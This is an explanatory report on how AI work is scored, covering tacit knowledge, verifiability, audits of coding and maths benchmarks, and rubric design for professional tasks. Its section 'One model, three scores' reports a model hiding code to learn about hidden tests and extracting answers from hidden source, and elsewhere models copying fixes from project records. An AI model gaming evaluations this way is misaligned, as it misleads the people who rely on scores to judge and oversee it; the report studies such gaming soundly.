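A standard learned from examples can fail on cases unlike those examples. The column also describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers showed pure static to a leading image-recognition network. The network classified one pattern as a robin, with more than 99.5% certainty. It had been trained only on meaningful pictures, so it had not learned to reject noise. By contrast, a written rule, such as the rule that debits must equal credits, applies to any set of accounts, including ones unlike any the accountant has seen.

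Economists revised their forecasts accordingly. In *What can machine learning do? Workforce implications*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including well-defined inputs and outputs, many examples, and clear feedback with definable goals and metrics. They did not require that anyone be able to state the procedure. They also listed the absence of long chains of reasoning from varied background knowledge. That condition has held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where Chuma and colleagues report that AI systems working with proof checkers now prove open conjectures. The feedback condition has held up better, since proof checkers provide feedback.

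In his 2025 blog post *Verifiability*, Karpathy applies his contrast between specifying and verifying to the job market. Someone forecasting the effect of computers in the 1980s should have asked whether a job consisted of mechanically applying easily specified rules, as typing and bookkeeping did. Today, he argues, the best predictor is whether an AI system can practise the task, which means it can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. When it can't practise, progress depends on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other training, which he considers weaker. He thinks this explains why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in creative or strategic work.

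Karpathy's contrast has a precedent in philosophy. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates and Meno discuss how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Polanyi answered that a scientist who sees a promising problem already has some tacit foreknowledge of its solution. In 1976 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, replied that tacit knowledge was unnecessary. He argued that a problem is well posed if there is a generator that produces candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one.

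Chuma and colleagues trace Simon's idea through a series of systems from AlphaGo, which plays Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. In each, a neural network proposes moves or steps, an exact test such as the rules of the game or a proof checker determines whether they succeed, and reinforcement learning uses the result to improve the network. Simon also expected rules of thumb that people could state to guide the search, but in the strongest systems learned weights guide it, and nobody can state what these contain. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the work without removing it. Much of their paper promotes their own memory architecture, which is more speculative, but this observation doesn't depend on it.

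### Procedure and standard in one table

Simon's test corresponds to the standard of success, and his generator does what a person would need a procedure to do. People may be able to state the standard, the procedure, both or neither.

| | People can state the standard | People can't fully state the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state the procedure** | Payroll | A staff appraisal that follows the company handbook |
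| **People can't fully state the procedure** | Go | A love letter |

Payroll is the kind of work Autor, Levy and Murnane had in mind. A clerk follows rules for wages, tax and pension contributions, and the same rules determine whether the amount on the payslip is right. One program can therefore do the work and another can check it.

The rules of Go don't explain how to win, but they determine the winner, so a system can play against copies of itself millions of times and get an exact result from each game. The rules don't score individual moves, and commentators can disagree about how good a move was. Training doesn't require settling those disagreements, because enough finished games reveal which kinds of move tend to lead to wins.

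The staff appraisal is the reverse of Go, because its steps are codified but managers disagree about what makes an appraisal good. The handbook may require a manager to collect the year's figures, ask two colleagues for comments, hold a one-hour meeting and fill in six boxes. A program could confirm most of this. Some managers want the appraisal to help the employee improve, while others want a record that will protect the company if it has to dismiss her. An AI system rewarded for completing the steps would learn to produce complete forms. This case is more deceptive than the love letter because there are so many easy criteria that a developer may not notice that none of them measures quality.

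There is no reliable recipe for a love letter, and only its recipient can judge whether it succeeds. She can probably tell which of two letters moves her more, but can't say in advance what the next one should contain. A rubric might require a shared memory and forbid clichés, and a letter could satisfy both and still fail to move her. Her own verdict would be valid, but if she were asked to rank sixteen drafts, her rankings would soon depend more on her patience than on the letters.

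Payroll and Go are both easy to score, although people can state the procedure only for payroll. The appraisal and the letter are both hard to score by written criteria, although only the appraisal has a procedure. So whether a task's procedure is codified or tacit doesn't determine whether the task can be scored. Tacit knowledge hinders scoring only when the standard for judging the result is tacit.

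Even when tacit knowledge prevents people from writing complete criteria, their judgments can still be used for scoring. A witness who can't describe a face can pick out matching features from an Identikit, and the police can use her choices. A stated standard also doesn't guarantee a timely score. For example, a forecast of a distant election can't be scored until the result is known.

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman appears less hopeful in *Abilities and skills*, a chapter for the OECD on comparing people with AI. He writes that it is not yet possible to develop assessments that show how people differ in tacit knowledge, mainly because such knowledge is so hard to articulate. But his chapter also describes tests that avoid this problem for practical skills. During the First World War, the most successful tests for identifying competent mechanics, butchers and cooks required men to demonstrate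 the work. New York's licensing examination for barbers includes cutting hair. Someone who can write out a Beethoven sonata from memory may be unable to play it, so an examiner has to hear them play to assess that skill.

Tests of this kind score a performance without establishing what the performer knows. The score is usually enough for a developer who wants an AI system to produce a good haircut or a good proof. It is less useful for predicting how the system will handle something the test left out, because two systems can get the same score for different reasons.

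A task can also belong in both columns of the table. Chuma and colleagues recount that in July 2026 someone used an AI model called Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three, and that a short calculation can verify it. By the stated standard, the result is a complete success. But the mathematician Terence Tao said that the construction, as presented, looks like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own explanation to understand it. He also described a wider pattern in which people get results from AI systems but can't answer questions about them, which leads to fewer talks, workshops and collaborations. Mathematicians can state exactly what makes a counterexample correct, but they would find it much harder to state what makes one illuminating, and a program that checks correctness doesn't measure that.

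### Measurability in current economics

Recent economics has moved in the same direction as Karpathy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, replace the old division between routine and non-routine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work. They argue that any task that someone can reduce to a metric can be industrialised, however much training it used to require. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. This gives four zones:

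- In the Safe Industrial Zone, work is cheap to automate and affordable to verify.
- In the Runaway Risk Zone, it is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.
- In the Human Artisan Zone, it is hard to automate but possible to verify.
- In the Pure Tacit Zone, it is neither automatable nor verifiable.

Karpathy's account, in which AI systems learn well only where there is a check, seems to conflict with the size of the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is easy to automate but hard to verify. Part of the explanation is that a check can exist during training but not during use. A developer can train a model on old contracts for which lawyers have prepared answers, but when a client brings a new contract, there is no answer key and someone has to read it. Imitation explains more of the apparent conflict. A model that has read thousands of business plans can write one that looks right, whether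 or not the business would survive. Catalini and colleagues distinguish truly productive output from "merely plausible output", and imitation most easily produces the latter.

They expect the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check to widen. This prediction assumes that people will still do most of the checking. They reject using AI to check AI as a general solution, because systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes. The prediction would be weaker for work that people can convert into a form that a program can check, as mathematicians do when they write a proof in a formal language. Checking such work gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper. No such conversion is in sight for business plans and legal strategy.

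Catalini and colleagues also predict a shortage of people able to do the checking. Experts acquire judgement by doing routine work when they are young. If AI systems take over that work, fewer people will become experts, which the economists call the Missing Junior Loop. Existing experts also have reason to turn their experience into training data for the systems that may replace them, which the economists call the Codifier's Curse. The costs and benefits that Cowan and colleagues calculate are different for the expert, since the firm gets most of the benefit of the codebook and she may lose her job to it.

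Some evidence suggests that routine use of AI can weaken the skills needed for checking. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after a few months of routine AI assistance, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. They also cite a study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it unaided. Both findings concern individuals, so they don't establish that whole professions will run short of competent reviewers.

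Young workers' employment is a more direct test of whether junior jobs are disappearing. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* mentions research that found a fall in employment of around 16% among younger workers in AI-exposed roles. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. They explain the pattern with the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. New graduates mainly offer what they learned from books and courses, and language models have learned from much of the same text. Older workers also have unwritten knowledge from experience, so they are harder to replace.

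Remote work could also explain why young workers are losing ground in the jobs most exposed to AI. Many of these are desk jobs that people can do from home. If juniors learn less when experienced colleagues are elsewhere, training them becomes more expensive, and firms have a reason to hire fewer of them with or without AI. Tacit knowledge matters in this explanation too, but because juniors can no longer easily pick it up. Looking at exposed jobs that people must do on site could help separate the two explanations. If young workers are losing ground there as well, remote work can't be the whole reason.

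Even if the codified-knowledge explanation is correct, it leaves open whether AI replaces juniors because they follow written procedures or because their work is easy to check. Sensible managers give new employees tasks with clear instructions and results they can check quickly, so junior work tends to have both properties. Employment figures for whole occupations can't separate the effects of these properties. A comparison of individual tasks could, if it included junior tasks with clear instructions but results people disagree about, and tasks with no instructions but an obvious test of success.

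## How complete are the tests and answer keys used for code and mathematics?

Code and mathematics are the usual examples of work that a program can score, but each check covers only the conditions that somebody built into it. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that some checks fail correct work and others pass work that its intended users would reject.

### What the checks measure

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that finds the median of a list, one test might check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2, and another that 4, 1, 3, 2 gives 2.5. A function that passes both may still crash on an empty list, or may contain nothing but those two lists and their answers.

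The SWE-bench family of benchmarks applies this method to real software projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Each task starts from an issue, a problem that somebody reported to an open-source project and a developer later fixed. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

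Tests of this kind check what the code does, but a project's maintainers care about more than that. A patch can pass every test but be hard to read, or repeat the same logic in six places that someone will later have to update together.

In mathematics, the simplest check compares a final answer with a key. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by specialists, uses this method. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Returning the answer as a mathematical object avoids a common error in more basic grading systems, which may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different numbers.

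An answer key doesn't cover the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Epoch AI has reviewers look for problems that a model could solve by such shortcuts or by matching patterns, which reduces the risk of accepting bad reasoning but can't remove it. Answer keys also work only for questions with a definite answer, so they can't be used for a task such as proving that there are infinitely many primes.

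Epoch AI limits its collection of unsolved problems to those whose solutions are mathematical objects or algorithms that a program can test. It acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that this excludes very many important questions. Even for the remaining questions, passing the test may not prove that a solution is correct. For example, a program can confirm that a new method factors particular large numbers within a time limit, but not that it works for all such numbers.

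A proof checker such as Lean checks the reasoning itself. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The scoring program also has to reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for a missing argument or add the desired conclusion as a new axiom. With those precautions, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely to get through.

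But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes it in Lean and forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, a model can prove it in one line, because any such number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula that subtracts natural numbers may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook.

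### Checks that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

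In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. For example, a task from the Python tool pylint asks for a change to the tool's diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is named in the original developer's fix but not in the task description. A working solution without a function of that name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root in an equation solver, but its tests come from a fix for three issues. Models often fixed the missing root but failed because of the other two issues.

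OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If no model could pass the faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

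The same faults can also raise a score. A model whose training data included the original fix may reproduce the function name that the tests require, and so pass where a solution written from the description alone would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

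OpenAI therefore recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers took tasks from companies' private code and from projects whose licences discourage AI developers from training on them. They also expanded vague issue reports into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and sometimes specified the interface of the new code, so that a model would have enough information to solve the task.

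These precautions didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found faults in 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The other, by five software engineers per task, found faults in 249 (34.1%). The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both totals could be too low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

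In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so models must have passed faulty tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. By the agents' count, the figure is at least 8%. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or found the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

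Mathematical answer keys have had similar flaws. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in twenty needed correction. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's June version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Reviewers may have missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

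According to a summary of Epoch AI's announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed broadly similar. Scores would rise if errors in the old key had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The stable ranking suggests that the faulty version was still useful for comparing models, though it understated how many problems they could solve.

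### Code that passes but isn't usable

Examining a model's failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but auditors have to examine the work that passed to find out whether tests are too lenient.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or typing rules. One of the four didn't correctly do what the task asked.

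METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a patch that passed the tests up to standard, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch. So the tests did identify patches that had much of the work done. The figures are rough, the sample was tiny, and the reviewers hadn't written the original code. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a small company might have accepted some of the patches.

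METR (2026) published a larger comparison with better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, examined 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. Nearly all the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

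The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem, faults the tests should have caught.

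The 68% figure shows that replacing tests with expert review makes evaluation less consistent, since a maintainer may reject a change that the project once accepted. On average, though, the maintainers rated the human fixes as about 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so they seem to have disagreed mostly over minor changes.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had led the field on release.

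One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, whereas OpenAI had found faulty tests in more than half of its sample. The results differ partly because OpenAI selected tasks that its model struggled with, and partly because the two organisations applied different standards. OpenAI looked for tests that would reject a patch that works, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge it, so rejecting a working but badly written patch is an error only by OpenAI's standard. A faulty test also does no harm when the patch it rejects is wrong anyway. METR's sample is small enough that the true rate could be several times higher than one in 27, but the result suggests that the share of faulty tasks isn't a good estimate of the share of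 good patches that fail.

Review by maintainers takes too long to repeat for every new model. Even if an engineer who had just done a task could grade an AI system's version in 5% of the time the task took, grading twenty versions would take as long as doing the task once. Developers therefore keep using test suites, even though they know the tests miss some problems.

### One model, three scores

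A test suite also can't determine which ways of passing are fair. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same software.

METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

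METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because the exclusion leaves no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about the model's limits.

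Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that finding the answer is equivalent to working it out. The data can't confirm either assumption. A customer who needs new software would prefer to count the attempt as a failure, because in real work there is no hidden answer to find. Someone who wants to know how well the model can get round restrictions might regard the exploit as the most important result.

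METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals from other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A benchmark therefore needs written criteria for what a model may do as well as for what it must produce, and these can also have gaps.

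### Repairs and unstated requirements

In September 2026, Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it described as cleaner and harder to game. It acknowledged that benchmarks built on open-source issues have real limitations, but saw them as a reason to improve the benchmark rather than retire it. Correcting faults makes a benchmark fairer and its scores easier to interpret, but people can correct only the faults they have found. Stronger models also keep producing solutions that the test writers never considered.

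Correcting a task can also create a new problem. In the pylint task, adding the name `get_annotation` to the description would make the test fair, but it would turn one developer's arbitrary choice into a requirement and give the model part of the design. Rewriting the test to accept any name avoids this, but the new test might miss a fault that the old one caught. Neither change would test whether the code is easy to maintain.

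The software used to run a benchmark can also have faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it found and fixed problems in the software it used. If such problems aren't fixed, a model can lose marks because of the machine its code ran on.

OpenAI thinks many of the faults arise because developers wrote the material for another purpose. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before accepting it, and the accompanying tests are meant to confirm that particular change, not to define every acceptable solution to the original issue. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. This should reduce mismatches between descriptions and tests, although the developers will still leave out anything they don't think to mention.

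In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) distinguishes tacit context from implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other sources. For example, a naming convention that every other file in the project follows would be implicit. OpenAI's reviewing agents could handle implicit context, since they read nearby code and the project's conventions to decide whether a vague description still gave a model enough information. They could not discover tacit context this way, such as an expectation that the client never thought to mention.

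Shaw repeats an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to show how this can make a precise requirement fail. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was programmed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst. The engineers who wrote the requirement had used "controlled variables" to mean the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to include the valve setting, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The software did what the programmers intended, and a unit test or formal proof based on their reading would have succeeded.

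A requirement can also depend on users the developers don't know about. Shaw describes a program for measuring semiconductor wafers that collected some data for internal use. When its developer changed what it collected, other users complained because they had come to rely on the unpublished data. Even fixing a bug can cause trouble if other users have adjusted their own software to compensate for it. The project's tests would probably pass in both cases, since whoever wrote them had no reason to check for uses they didn't know about.

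## How are rubrics for professional work written and applied?

Professional work rarely has a test suite or an answer key, so developers often use rubrics to score contract summaries or medical advice, usually with a separate rubric for each task.

### From a lawyer's notes to a score

A lawyer writing a rubric for the two-page contract summary might begin with "The summary explains the payment terms accurately and clearly." A draft that gives the 45-day deadline but omits the supplier's right to suspend the service meets only part of this criterion, so two graders could reasonably give it different marks. The lawyer therefore splits the sentence into atomic criteria, each covering one thing that a summary either does or doesn't do. The grader then decides "whether" a summary meets each criterion rather than "how much", as Chen and colleagues describe it.

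Next she gives each criterion a weight according to how much it matters to this client, and adds a criterion for a harmful error that the summary should avoid. An LLM judge receives the request, the summary and one criterion, and returns 1 if the summary meets it and 0 if not. It repeats this for every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues combine the results into a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

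Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is the judge's 1 or 0 for that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a task with twenty criteria has the same maximum reward as a task with seven.

A verifiable reward is the case with a single criterion of weight 1. The formula then reduces to c₁, the verifier's pass or fail.

The table applies the formula to two drafts of the contract summary. Draft A omits the suspension clause and its exception for disputes. Draft B covers every clause but adds a right for the client to cancel at any time, which the contract doesn't contain.

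| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that payment is due within 45 days of receiving an invoice | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| States that the supplier may suspend the service over late payment | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the exception for disputed payments | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Invents no rights or duties | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A reader without legal training could follow it | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **25** | **17/25 = 0.68** | **17/25 = 0.68** |

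The two drafts get the same score, but most clients would be worse off with Draft B. A client that pays on time may never need to know about the suspension clause, but a client that signs because it expects to be able to leave could be stuck for years.

The lawyer could raise the weight for inventing nothing from 8 to 12. Draft A would then score 21/29, or 0.72, and Draft B 17/29, or 0.59. But a third draft that covers every clause and invents only a duty to confirm each invoice by email would also score 0.59, although its error would lead to no more than a few unnecessary emails. To score the two errors differently, the lawyer would need one criterion for serious inventions, another for minor ones, and a rule for telling them apart.

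Some rubrics use negative weights for harmful errors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that weights in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for medical conversations, run from −10 to +10. If the lawyer replaced "invents no rights or duties" with "invents a right or duty" at −8, her weights would add up to 9, and a faultless summary would score 17/9. She would have to divide by the total of the positive weights, 17, which would give Drafts A and B 9/17 each.

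Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing such criteria positively, as in the table. Both versions rank the drafts in the same order, but an empty page scores 0 with the negative wording and 8/25, or 0.32, with the positive wording, because it contains nothing invented.

The weights are rough judgements. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and set the corresponding weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. The judge can then penalise a disastrous fabrication more than a trivial one, but nobody can recompute its score from verdicts on the individual criteria.

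### Rubrics by the thousand

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or nearly ten criteria per conversation (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, 2026). Each criterion targets a specific expectation, such as factual accuracy or suitable escalation, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many.

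Researchers can also apply these rubrics to other products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to evaluate 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows with its search results. GPT-4.1 produced 41,180 verdicts in total. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses for checking LLM judges. Researchers compare a judge's grades with the physicians' using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high if the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and rarely marks others as met. Averaging the two scores prevents a judge from doing well by marking everything as met. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reports that on 52 HealthBench cases, judges working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against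 the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

The judges therefore came close to the physicians' own level of agreement, which was far from perfect. But the physicians graded only the 34 consensus criteria, so their grades can't be used to directly check the judges on the tens of thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, where a judge may need more specialised knowledge.

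*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer rubrics to grade AI agents on reproducing the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper, arranged as trees. Each tree starts with the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. It then branches into the separate contributions and the steps that each requires, until every criterion at the bottom is narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

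The judge marks only these bottom criteria, and a program calculates the higher-level scores as weighted averages. If one branch carries a quarter of the total weight and a criterion carries a fifth of that branch's weight, the criterion is worth a twentieth of the final score. The weights reflect how important a result is to the paper, regardless of how hard it is to produce.

Some criteria concern whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results matched the paper. An agent can therefore earn partial credit even when its experiment fails. However, scoring only some of the criteria can mislead. When Starace and colleagues scored OpenAI's o1 model on the code criteria alone, the results correlated at only 0.48 with its full scores.

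Each rubric took many tens of hours over several weeks. Two research engineers wrote a draft, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it, often over several rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours, while an automated judge using o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge on five partial replications that people had already graded. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. A judge using o1 reached 0.84 but cost about $830 per paper. They took the human grades as correct, so the test doesn't measure how often two experts would have given the same marks.

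Few organisations can get this much expert time. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark for chemists, physicists, financiers and consultants, has only 80 tasks. It says such collections are small because each task takes a long time and suitable professionals are hard to recruit. Starace and colleagues had tried to save time by asking models to write the rubrics, but the models of the time couldn't do so reliably from start to finish.

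In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of rubrics between clinicians and a language model. The benchmark contains 718 simulated conversations in which a user discloses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A clinician wrote the user's side of each conversation and some notes. For 659 of the conversations, a language model turned the notes into a draft rubric of seven criteria. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The finished rubrics contain 6,901 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 20.

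Although the clinicians changed most of the wording, the draft still influenced the final criteria. The drafting model was told to write one criterion for each of seven aspects of crisis support, including safety disclaimers, so every conversation has a criterion about disclaimers. The median model tested meets only 8.3% of these. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of this criterion comes from their drafting method and is not a clinical finding.

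Three LLM judges vote on each criterion. The researchers chose them by comparing the verdicts of 455 possible panels with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best panel's agreement with individual clinicians was 0.732, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves. A majority vote removes some of the random error in a single person's verdicts, so the higher figure doesn't make the panel more expert than the clinicians. Choosing the best of 455 panels could have inflated the figure, but it was still 0.726 when the researchers tested the choice on conversations they hadn't used to make it.

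Scores depend on how researchers combine the verdicts on individual criteria. The best of 25 models earned 88.4% of the available weight but met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. Small failure rates compound, so a model that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

Scores also depend on which replies in a conversation count. Rein and colleagues give credit only for the final reply. If they also gave credit for earlier replies, another 13.5% of criteria would pass. Someone in distress might well remember a helpline the model mentioned two messages earlier, but might also need to hear it again.

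### Comparing whole deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, bases its main results on expert comparisons rather than a rubric. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from a model and a professional. The deliverables included spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and the experts could consider anything that affected quality, including structure and appearance.

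The average comparison took more than an hour. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each deliverable, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons. That is roughly a year's work for one person if each comparison is done separately. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. Its choices matched theirs 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

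These percentages can't be compared directly with the figures for rubric judges. Two clinicians may agree that a reply names a crisis line but disagree about which of two replies is better overall. Agreement on narrow criteria therefore doesn't show that the total score reflects the quality of the whole reply. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores follow clinicians' overall judgement.

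The experts also explained their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the explanations and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other companies' models most often failed to follow instructions. They then told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and check the layout. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Here the criteria came from the reasons experts gave after judging the work, whereas a rubric author has to write the criteria before the work is judged.

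The experts in GDPval could sometimes guess from a deliverable's style which company's model had produced it, and Grok's output occasionally included its name. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Its agreement rates therefore come from self-contained work with detailed instructions, and may not hold for the parts of a job that professionals find hardest to explain.

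### Writing better criteria

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data. They give four pieces of advice on writing rubrics, based on the ComplexConstraints dataset. It has 75 public prompts with 1,559 criteria, and another 1,000 prompts for training.

Mehta and colleagues' first concern is that rubric writers can split criteria too finely. A lawyer checking whether a summary covers a contract's suspension clause could write separate criteria for mentioning the supplier, suspension and late payment. A summary stating that the supplier may never suspend the service over late payment would pass all three despite contradicting the clause. They recommend stopping at the smallest unit that still means something, which here is the full statement that the supplier may suspend the service if payment is late.

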